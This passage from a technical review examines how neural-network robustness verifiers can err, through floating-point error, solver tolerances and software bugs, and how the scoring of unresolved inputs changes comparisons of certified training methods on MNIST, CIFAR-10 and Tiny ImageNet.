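False proofs are more serious. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found perturbations that fooled the running network on images a complete verifier had barely certified. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, which misled every verifier they tested. This shows that a bound on a network's exact output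 may not hold for what the deployed program computes. It doesn't show how often ordinary networks fail in this way, because they designed these networks to mislead verifiers.

One protection is to demand a larger margin. If no deployed score differs from its exact value by more than δ, a proof that m(x) is greater than 2δ covers the deployed network too. It is hard to find a δ that is valid on the intended hardware and still small enough to be useful.

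### Tolerances near the exact radius

Numerical solvers usually treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by no more than a small tolerance, so a perturbation that almost changes the answer can pass as a counterexample.

Troxell and colleagues tested this with some of their 225 tasks that are robust by construction. For each wrong class, they used a mixed-integer program to find the smallest perturbation at which that class scores at least as high as the true one. The smallest of these values is the exact radius r\*, and the network is robust for every ε below it. They then set ε between 0.5 and 0.99999 times r\*.

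Several verifiers reported false counterexamples at 0.999 times r\*. Over all 225 tasks, Marabou wrongly reported five as non-robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. If the 225 tasks were a test set, Marabou's five errors would put the upper bound at 97.8%, although R is 100%.

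The known answers may be wrong too. The mixed-integer program also runs on a numerical solver, so at 0.99999 times r\*, an error of just over 0.001% in r\* could make the label wrong. For another 22 tasks, which use polynomial networks, the label is based on a numerical search that found no point on the decision boundary within the region, which is the same kind of evidence as a failed attack. But none of the eight false claims involved these tasks.

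### Software bugs

Troxell and colleagues also built tasks with ε above r\*, where a counterexample must exist, and found a bug that produced false "robust" verdicts. In a classifier with ten classes, an attack can succeed with any of the nine wrong classes, so the verifier should report robustness only after ruling out all nine. One of its preliminary routines appeared to return the result for only the last wrong class it checked. If an attack could succeed with the first wrong class but not with the last, the routine could report the network as robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

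Such errors are hard to notice because ordinary benchmarks don't include the correct verdicts. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) hid counterexamples in small networks, so that any "robust" verdict on the affected inputs is known to be false. They trained each network to misclassify, by a small margin, chosen points near the edge of the perturbation region, while using adversarial training to make it resist attacks elsewhere. They kept only the counterexamples that both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts had missed, which left 206 in 26 networks.

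α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false verdicts when they split on the states of units, all on two networks with average pooling (layers that replace each patch of values with its mean). Both tools relied on a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the step between patches always equals the patch size. The developers fixed it after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou did worse, calling 29 of 30 such inputs robust on three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in the interaction with an external solver, but the cause is still unknown.

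Two verifiers that share a library may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Counting an input as verified if any verifier proves it is also risky, because the pooled count includes every verifier's false proofs.

Error rates can be much higher for tools designed for other kinds of programs. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which on average gave correct verdicts on 11% of tasks and incorrect verdicts on 3%. The 3% makes the tools look more reliable than they are, because most runs ended without a verdict. Of the 1,018 verdicts the tools gave, 225 (22%) were wrong.

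Most of the errors were false alarms. CBMC reported 121 violations that don't exist, Pinaka 82 and UAutomizer 12. Only PeSCo wrongly declared programs safe, in 10 of its 34 "safe" verdicts. On the 180 tasks that call functions from C's mathematical library, supplying code for those functions removed almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's false alarms, at least with one of the two libraries tested. It made little difference on the other 732 tasks. These rates don't apply to specialised neural network verifiers, but they show why error rates should be calculated per verdict rather than per task.

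### Replaying counterexamples

A counterexample is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that the perturbed input lies within ε of the original, then run the network on it and see whether it is misclassified.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the organisers checked counterexamples by running the inputs through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignoring the outputs the tools had reported. Because of rounding, some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, so the organisers scored the contest twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001.

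The table shows how many verdicts that a property holds counted as correct under each rule.

| Verifier | No tolerance | Small tolerance | Now counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 12 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 382 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 18 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 19 |

A tolerance of one millionth changed the scoring of 433 verdicts from correct to incorrect, mostly for SobolBox, which infers its verdicts from samples. Some of those verdicts may still be true. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample only to the relaxed one.

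Under the 2026 competition's new rule, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. In that competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 tasks and had one incorrect result. nnenum had 58 incorrect results, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955 after a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. These totals include missing counterexamples, so they are not counts of false verdicts.

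### Checking proofs

A "robust" verdict covers infinitely many perturbations, so running the network can't confirm it. The verifier has to supply a certificate that a separate program can check.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues developed such certificates for Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). For each branch of the search, the verifier records how to combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. For example, the constraints in one branch might imply p ≤ 1 and q ≤ 1, while a counterexample would need p + q ≥ 3. Adding the first two gives p + q ≤ 2, so the branch contains no counterexample. The checker repeats the addition and confirms that the branches together cover every case. The checker is much simpler than the verifier, so it is less likely to have bugs, and it can use exact arithmetic.

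Zhou and colleagues note that proof production works only for the verifier it was built for. The competition doesn't require certificates yet, and both the 2025 and 2026 reports describe them as a longer-term goal. A certificate also applies only to the network it describes, so its proof may not hold for the deployed network if the two differ.

### Scoring a doubtful verdict

The safest treatment of a doubtful verdict is to move the input to the unresolved group:

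- **A doubtful proof.** V falls by one and the lower bound falls by 1/N. The upper bound stays where it is.
- **A doubtful counterexample.** F falls by one and the upper bound rises by 1/N. The lower bound stays where it is.

Moving a verified or falsified input to the unresolved group widens the interval by 1/N, so an interval that contained R before still contains it. Moving the input to the opposite group would be a mistake, because a failed counterexample doesn't prove robustness. An input whose counterexample works only within a tolerance also belongs in the unresolved group, unless the paper defines robustness for one particular implementation and the counterexample works there.

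If a bug affects a whole class of networks, all "robust" verdicts that depended on the faulty code are doubtful. Removing only the verdicts that an attack has disproved would leave the false ones whose counterexamples are hardest to find.

### Randomized smoothing and abstention

Some methods accept a small chance of error. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certify large networks by building a new classifier g from the original one. For a given image, g returns the class that the original network predicts most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each pixel value.

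Let p be the probability of that class, and suppose p is above 1/2. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, this radius is 0.64. The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it:

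1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p that exceeds the true value with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius calculated from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which the procedure returns the correct class with a radius of at least r. Abstentions count against the classifier, as timeouts do under the usual convention. More computing can resolve some abstentions, as it can some timeouts. If 50,300 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower confidence bound is about 0.498 and the procedure abstains. If the same share of a million copies agreed, the bound would be about 0.501, enough for a certificate with a very small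 radius.

For each image, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% (α = 0.001). Over 10,000 images, that allows at most ten false certificates on average. If the noise is independent across images, there are no more than 21 with 99.9% confidence, so certified accuracy is too high by at most about 0.2 percentage points. A stricter α reduces the largest possible radius only slightly. If every noisy copy agrees, that radius is 3.8σ at α = 0.001 and 3.6σ at α = 0.0000001. At the stricter level, all 10,000 certificates are correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.

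These figures are not directly comparable with those in earlier sections, because they describe g rather than the original network and because r limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value.

### Bounds estimated from samples

PT-LiRPA, introduced in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), uses randomness in the proof itself. Methods such as CROWN need a guaranteed range for the input of each ReLU. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random points from the perturbation region and uses the observed values to estimate narrower ranges. Fewer ReLUs then appear unstable, so the final bounds are tighter and the verifier can return verdicts on more inputs, with a stated confidence of at least 99%.

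A rare perturbation can push a unit outside its estimated range, and the linear bounds may then fail at the point where the network answers wrongly. Randomized smoothing instead uses sampling to estimate a single probability. If that estimate is valid, the theorem covers every perturbation within the radius.

Random sampling can easily miss harmful perturbations that fill a very small share of the region. If that share is s, n independent random points all miss them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is 0.1%, about 6,900 points give a 99.9% chance of hitting at least one. Smaller shares still matter, because an attacker chooses the perturbation and needs only one that works. In the SoundnessBench networks with ten inputs, each hidden counterexample lies in a corner that makes up about 10⁻²⁰ of the region, so uniform sampling has practically no chance of landing there.

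Probabilistic verdicts already appear in the competition. For larger networks, NNV can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox's developer describes its "holds" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Such answers can improve a tool's score. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a guess gains points on average if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The threshold is lower if wrong guesses escape the penalty because nobody finds a counterexample.

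A verdict that is only probably right should count as unresolved in certified accuracy, with the probabilistic result in a separate column. If a verifier proves 6,000 of 10,000 inputs robust and a sampling method finds another 500 probably robust, certified accuracy (V/N) is 60%. The paper can also report 65%, with the confidence level and whether that level applies to each input or to the whole test set.

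## What the conventions do to comparisons

Papers usually report certified accuracy to compare networks, training methods or verifiers. How a paper scores unresolved inputs can change the outcome of some of these comparisons but not others.

### When the bounds settle a comparison

Let L be a network's lower bound, V/N, and H its upper bound, 1 − F/N. For two networks A and B, tested on the same inputs at the same ε, the difference in true robust accuracy satisfies

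L_A − H_B ≤ R_A − R_B ≤ H_A − L_B.

The results therefore prove that A is more robust than B on the test set only if L_A is greater than H_B, meaning that A would still be more robust if none of its unresolved inputs were robust and all of B's were. The two networks don't need the same verifier or time limit, because each bound is valid as long as the verdicts behind it are correct.

Often network A has both the higher lower bound L and the higher upper bound H, but the two networks' intervals overlap. A then leads under all three conventions, including the resolved-only rate, because L/(L + 1 − H) rises when either bound rises. A also has the higher true robust accuracy, R = (1 − ρ)L + ρH, whenever ρ, the robust share of the unresolved inputs, is the same for both networks.

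That is still not a proof, because ρ can differ greatly between networks, as it did for the two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues revisited.

If A has the higher lower bound and B the higher upper bound, the convention decides which network looks better.

### A reversal on MNIST

In one clear example, Xiao and colleagues trained two networks for MNIST at ε = 0.3, a control and one with the penalty on unstable ReLUs, then ran the same verifier on all 10,000 test images for both. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

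| | Control | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, V | 7,799 | 8,068 |
| Falsified, F | 1,617 | 1,830 |
| Unresolved, U | 584 | 102 |
| Score if unresolved images count as non-robust | 77.99% | 80.68% |
| Score if they are left out | 82.83% | 81.51% |
| Score if they count as robust | 83.83% | 81.70% |

The network with the penalty leads by 2.7 points under the usual convention. But the control leads by 1.3 points if unresolved images are left out and by 2.1 points if they count as robust.

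To find the break-even point, let u be the number of the control's 584 unresolved images on which it is robust, and w the same number for the other network's 102. The control is more robust if

7,799 + u > 8,068 + w, or u > 269 + w.

Since w lies between 0 and 102, the control is certainly ahead if u is above 371, about 64% of its unresolved images, and certainly behind if u is below 269, about 46%. Between those values, which network is ahead depends on w. If the same share of unresolved images were robust for both networks, they would tie at a share of about 56%.

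The ranking also depends on the attack used to set the upper bound. The upper bounds above come from counterexamples that the verifier found. Under PGD alone, the control scores 91.64% and the network with the penalty scores 92.05%, which reverses the order again. PGD missed at least 781 non-robust images on the control and at least 1,035 on the network with the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues made the same comparison in four other settings. The last two columns of the table give the share of the control's unresolved images that would have to be robust for the control to be certainly behind or certainly ahead. All bounds come from the verifier alone.

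| Setting | Control | With the penalty | Unresolved left out (control / penalty) | Control behind if below | Control ahead if above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% | 94.3% / 94.4% | 96% | 98% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% | 90.3% / 90.0% | 78% | 83% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% | 82.8% / 81.5% | 46% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% | 47.8% / 46.8% | 9% | 48% |
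| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 7.09–33.46% | 20.27–22.74% | 9.6% / 20.8% | 50% | 59% |

Xiao and colleagues correctly report that the penalty raised provable accuracy in every setting. But the control also has the higher upper bound in every setting, so none of the five comparisons proves that the penalty made a network more robust. One would expect this pattern when one network is harder to verify, because the verifier finishes fewer proofs on it, which lowers L, and fewer searches for counterexamples, which raises H.

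However, some of the five cases are more uncertain than others. To match the other network, the control would have to be robust on nearly all of its 287 unresolved images on MNIST at ε = 0.1, but on less than half of its unresolved images on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

The rule does settle some comparisons in the same experiments. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks with a version of the penalty that needs less computation but uses looser bounds on each ReLU's input. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, this version's interval is 76.70% to 79.12%. The verifier proved 80.68% for the original version, so the original is more robust on these images under any convention. The same holds for MNIST at ε = 0.2 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, but in the other two settings the intervals overlap.

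### Certified training methods under one benchmark

Mao and colleagues list certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for networks trained with six certified training methods: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP, TAPS and STAPS. The two figures are lower and upper bounds on each network's robust accuracy. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and a PGD attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.

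| CIFAR-10 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99–56.10% | 35.28–35.48% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11–57.28% | 32.59–32.77% |
| TAPS | 61.27–62.62% | 35.25–35.69% |
| SABR | 63.61–65.56% | 35.34–36.11% |
| STAPS | 64.21–66.09% | 35.11–35.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41–67.69% | 35.41–36.02% |

At ε = 2/255, the MTL-IBP network is provably more robust than the TAPS network, because its lower bound of 64.41% is above the TAPS upper bound of 62.62%. It is not provably more robust than the STAPS or SABR network. Its lower and upper bounds are both higher than theirs, so it ranks first under all three conventions, but its true robust accuracy could be up to 1.68 points below that of STAPS. The same rule separates all the other pairs. IBP ranks lowest, then CROWN-IBP, then TAPS, with the remaining three above them.

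At ε = 8/255, the rule ranks CROWN-IBP below the other five networks but cannot rank those five against each other. Their intervals all contain the range from 35.41% to 35.48%, so they could be equally robust.

The ranking of MTL-IBP and SABR at this radius depends on how unresolved images are scored. The verifier proved seven more images robust for MTL-IBP (3,541 against 3,534), but researchers also found nine more counterexamples for it. MTL-IBP leads by 0.07 points if unresolved images count as non-robust, and SABR leads by 0.09 points if they count as robust. If they are left out, MTL-IBP leads by about 0.01 points.

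Six networks make 15 pairs, and the benchmark has five settings. The number of pairs that the rule separates varies widely:

| Setting | Pairs separated, of 15 |
|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 13 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 14 |

The intervals on MNIST at ε = 0.1 are at most 0.07 points wide, so differences of a few hundredths of a point are often enough to separate two results. At ε = 0.3 the widths range from 0.39 to 0.78 points, while the highest and lowest certified accuracies are only 0.31 points apart.

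The rule can also apply to networks with a certified accuracy of "about 0%", because their upper bounds are still informative. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack puts the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy at no more than 93.83%. TAPS (93.95%), CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP (both 93.90%) have higher certified accuracies, so all three are provably more robust than the PGD-trained network on the test set. Mao and colleagues point out only that TAPS does better under attack, which is weaker evidence because it compares two upper bounds.

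### From networks to training methods

A proof that one network is more robust than another doesn't show that its training method is better. Training involves random choices, and a second run with the same settings gives a different network.

Mao and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, STAPS has the lowest certified accuracy of the five overlapping methods in the main results, at 35.11%, but its average over the three seeds is 35.32%, the highest of all six methods. The standard deviations at this radius range from 0.18 to 0.62 points, so the order of the top five is mostly noise.

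Variation between seeds also weakens the comparison between CROWN-IBP and IBP at ε = 2/255, even though the rule separates the two networks. Over three seeds, the methods average 56.69% and 55.32%, with standard deviations of about 0.6 points each, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence about the two methods. The gap of more than two points between TAPS and SABR is much more reliable, because their standard deviations are only 0.09 and 0.22 points.

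Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds. That threshold covers randomness in training but not unresolved inputs. A sensible comparison of methods accounts for both by training several networks per method and reporting an interval for each.

Tuning training settings on the test set adds a further bias. Kaulen and colleagues say that researchers commonly do this, and they did it too for comparability. When they tuned on separate validation images, the trade-offs were worse in every case on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. The bounds remain correct for the test images but overstate how well the networks would do on new ones.

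### Baselines quoted from other papers

Complete verification takes a lot of computation, so researchers who propose a new training method often copy the certified accuracies of older methods from earlier papers. Mao and colleagues object that the verifiers and time limits differ, and that researchers tend to tune the older methods too little. An older method's figure may be low because the verifier was weak, the training settings were poor, or the method is worse.

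One study retrained all the methods with one codebase, systematic tuning and one verification procedure with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, previously published certified accuracy was 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best newer methods, so IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified. Under these common conditions, the figures were 93.80% and 93.95%, and IBP left only 2.48% more images uncertified.

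Kaulen and colleagues later retuned the methods and verified them with α,β-CROWN. The table shows MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in percentage points. The last column uses the highest certified accuracy they list for each method in their comparison with the literature.

| Setting | Original papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.55 |
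| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 9.07 |

The small leads at the larger radii disappeared, while most of the large leads at the smaller radii remained. On Tiny ImageNet, the lead grew in the last column because better tuning helped MTL-IBP more than IBP.

Mao and colleagues consider it impossible to fully separate how much of the change comes from retuning and how much from verification. Their corrected code allows training settings that the older code didn't, so tuning and implementation affect each other. The older papers also report the best of three seeds, while the benchmark uses one fixed seed.

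For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified accuracy in the literature is 93.10%. The old training settings gave 93.18% in the new codebase, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. As a rough estimate, nine tenths of the 0.70-point gain came from tuning and the rest from everything else that changed.

The gain is split more evenly between verification and training for IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the figure rose from 52.85% to 55.99%. Kaulen and colleagues treat the older figure as a result of incomplete verification. Mao and colleagues also checked their own network with incomplete methods, which certified 54.22% with interval bounds and 54.57% with CROWN-IBP. If the older figure came from a check of similar strength, complete verification accounts for 1.4 to 1.8 points of the 3.1-point gain and better training for the rest. Because the standard deviation across seeds is 0.68 points, the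 evidence supports only a rough estimate of half each.

Small training choices can have effects of this size. Mao and colleagues kept the method and radius the same but varied the weight of one regularisation term, and certified accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%.

The codebase can matter even more. Mao and colleagues trained a smaller five-layer architecture with their own code and with that of De Palma and colleagues, using settings tuned for a larger network. With their own code, IBP scored slightly higher than MTL-IBP, at 92.88% against 92.49%. With De Palma and colleagues' code, MTL-IBP led by almost ten points, at 91.45% against 81.81%.

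Kaulen and colleagues tested their code by retraining published configurations and called the differences from published results negligible. However, for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their network scored 32.33% under incomplete verification, compared with a published 34.64%. That 2.3-point gap is several times the spread among the top five methods at that radius.

Older results can still be useful if the paper includes an upper bound. Kaulen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 60.94% for a retuned CROWN-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Mao and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network has an upper bound of 57.28%, so the retuned one is provably more robust, although the two groups used different verifiers. On Tiny ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 30.67%, which also exceeds the older upper bound of 28.49%. But the record of 64.54% for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10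 at ε = 2/255 doesn't prove an improvement, because the older network's upper bound is 67.69%.

Comparing certified accuracy figures requires the same test images and a compatible radius. Xiao and colleagues compare their networks with results from other papers, but their footnotes show that the figures from one of those papers cover 500 images instead of 10,000. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, that paper's figure is 82.00%, against 80.68% for the network with the penalty. With 500 images, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which is larger than the 1.32-point difference.

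On CIFAR-10, another rival has a certified accuracy of 26.67% at a radius of 7.65/255, while the network with the penalty has an upper bound of 22.74% at ε = 8/255. The higher figure doesn't prove that the rival is more robust, because robustness at a smaller radius doesn't imply robustness at a larger one. A lower bound at 8/255 does hold at 7.65/255, however, so a network whose certified accuracy at 8/255 exceeded a rival's upper bound at 7.65/255 would be more robust at both radii.

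### Two verifiers on one network

When two verifiers run on the same network, R is the same for both, so any difference in V comes from the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues rank the tools in VNN-COMP on this basis, with zero points for an unresolved task, so the competition scores don't measure which network is more robust.

Leaving out unresolved inputs can reverse a ranking of verifiers. Suppose two verifiers each prove 60 of 100 inputs robust, and the first finds 20 counterexamples while the second finds 10. The resolved-only rates are 75% and 86%, so the second verifier scores higher even though it finds fewer counterexamples. Counting unresolved inputs as robust also puts the second verifier ahead, 90% to 80%. A comparison of verifiers should report the number of inputs proved robust (V) and the number with counterexamples (F) separately, since a higher count is better for both.

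To get a better lower bound for the network, researchers can pool the inputs that either verifier proves robust. Mao and colleagues tried this with MN-BaB and OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on CIFAR-10:

| | Both verify | Only one verifies | Neither verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255 | 6,436 | 15 | 3,549 |
| ε = 8/255 | 3,537 | 9 | 6,454 |

If the verifiers had succeeded on unrelated images, more than 4,500 images at each radius would have been verified by only one of them. Mao and colleagues attribute the agreement to the similar principles behind the two tools. They decided that pooling wasn't worth the much longer running time and used only MN-BaB as the complete verifier in their main experiments.

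The counts match the 6,441 and 3,541 verified images that the main results list for the MTL-IBP networks. If these are the networks, pooling raises certified accuracy from 64.41% to 64.51% at the smaller radius and from 35.41% to 35.46% at the larger one. Neither gain resolves any other comparison. At ε = 8/255, the pooled count of 3,546 is still two images below IBP's upper bound of 3,548.

Pooling helps more when the verifiers work differently from each other. König combined pairs of CPU-based verifiers on 2,500 tasks per dataset and gave each verifier half the usual hour, so that a pair used no more computing time than a single tool. On MNIST, VeriNet alone solved 1,799 tasks and nnenum alone solved 1,754, while the pair solved 1,817. On CIFAR-10, Neurify alone solved 915 and VeriNet alone solved 841, while the pair solved 963.

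Not all of these gains raise the lower bound, because solved tasks include counterexamples, which lower the upper bound. On CIFAR-10, the five CPU-based verifiers in the study together found 946 counterexamples and only 26 proofs, so most of the 48 extra tasks the pair solved may be counterexamples.

MN-BaB and OVAL don't always agree so closely. In König's experiments with GPU-based verifiers, BaDNB, which belongs to the OVAL framework, solved 2,332 CIFAR-10 tasks, while MN-BaB solved 1,639. Three GPU-based verifiers together produced only 102 proofs on these tasks, so at least 591 of BaDNB's 693 extra results must be counterexamples. The two tools could still be nearly equal at proving robustness, as they were in the benchmark.

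The verifier that solves the most tasks isn't necessarily the most valuable addition to a pool. α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of the MNIST tasks, more than either of the other two GPU-based verifiers, but it solved none that both of the others missed. Removing it therefore wouldn't reduce the number of tasks the pool solves. MN-BaB solved 2,103 tasks, including 18 that neither of the others solved.

### The counts a paper needs to publish

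Readers can recompute every convention from a few whole numbers for each network and radius:

- **N**, the number of test inputs, and which inputs they are, since the first 1,000 images are not the same test as all 10,000.
- **The number of correctly classified inputs**, before any perturbation.
- **V**, the number of verified inputs.
- **F**, the number of falsified inputs, pooled over all attacks and verifiers, with misclassified inputs included.
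- **U**, the number of unresolved inputs, split into timeouts, "unknown" answers and failures such as crashes.

Readers can calculate U from the other counts, but printing it lets them check that V + F + U = N. The number of correctly classified inputs allows two more conversions. For the MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, the control classifies 9,775 images correctly and the network with the penalty 9,733. Of those images, 79.8% and 82.9% are verified, respectively. Among the images without a known counterexample, the verified shares, V/(V + U), are 93.0% and 98.8%.

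Percentages can replace the counts if they are precise enough. With 10,000 images, two decimal places give each count exactly. Xiao et al. and Mao et al. both report ordinary accuracy with lower and upper bounds, which is enough to calculate V, F and U. Kaulen et al. list only ordinary and certified accuracy when they compare their retuned networks with the literature. Readers can use those results as lower bounds but can't tell how many of the remaining images have counterexamples.

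Papers also need to state the radius, the verifier and its version, the time limit and what it applies to, the hardware, any early stopping, and the number of training seeds. These details help explain why two papers report different values of V for the same method, even though they don't appear in the formulas.

Pooling also requires a file with one verdict per input, along with the counterexamples. Publishing the trained network is even better, since other researchers can run newer verifiers and attacks on it and narrow the interval. Mao and colleagues released their trained networks with the benchmark, so others could settle the three-way comparison between SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255 without retraining anything.
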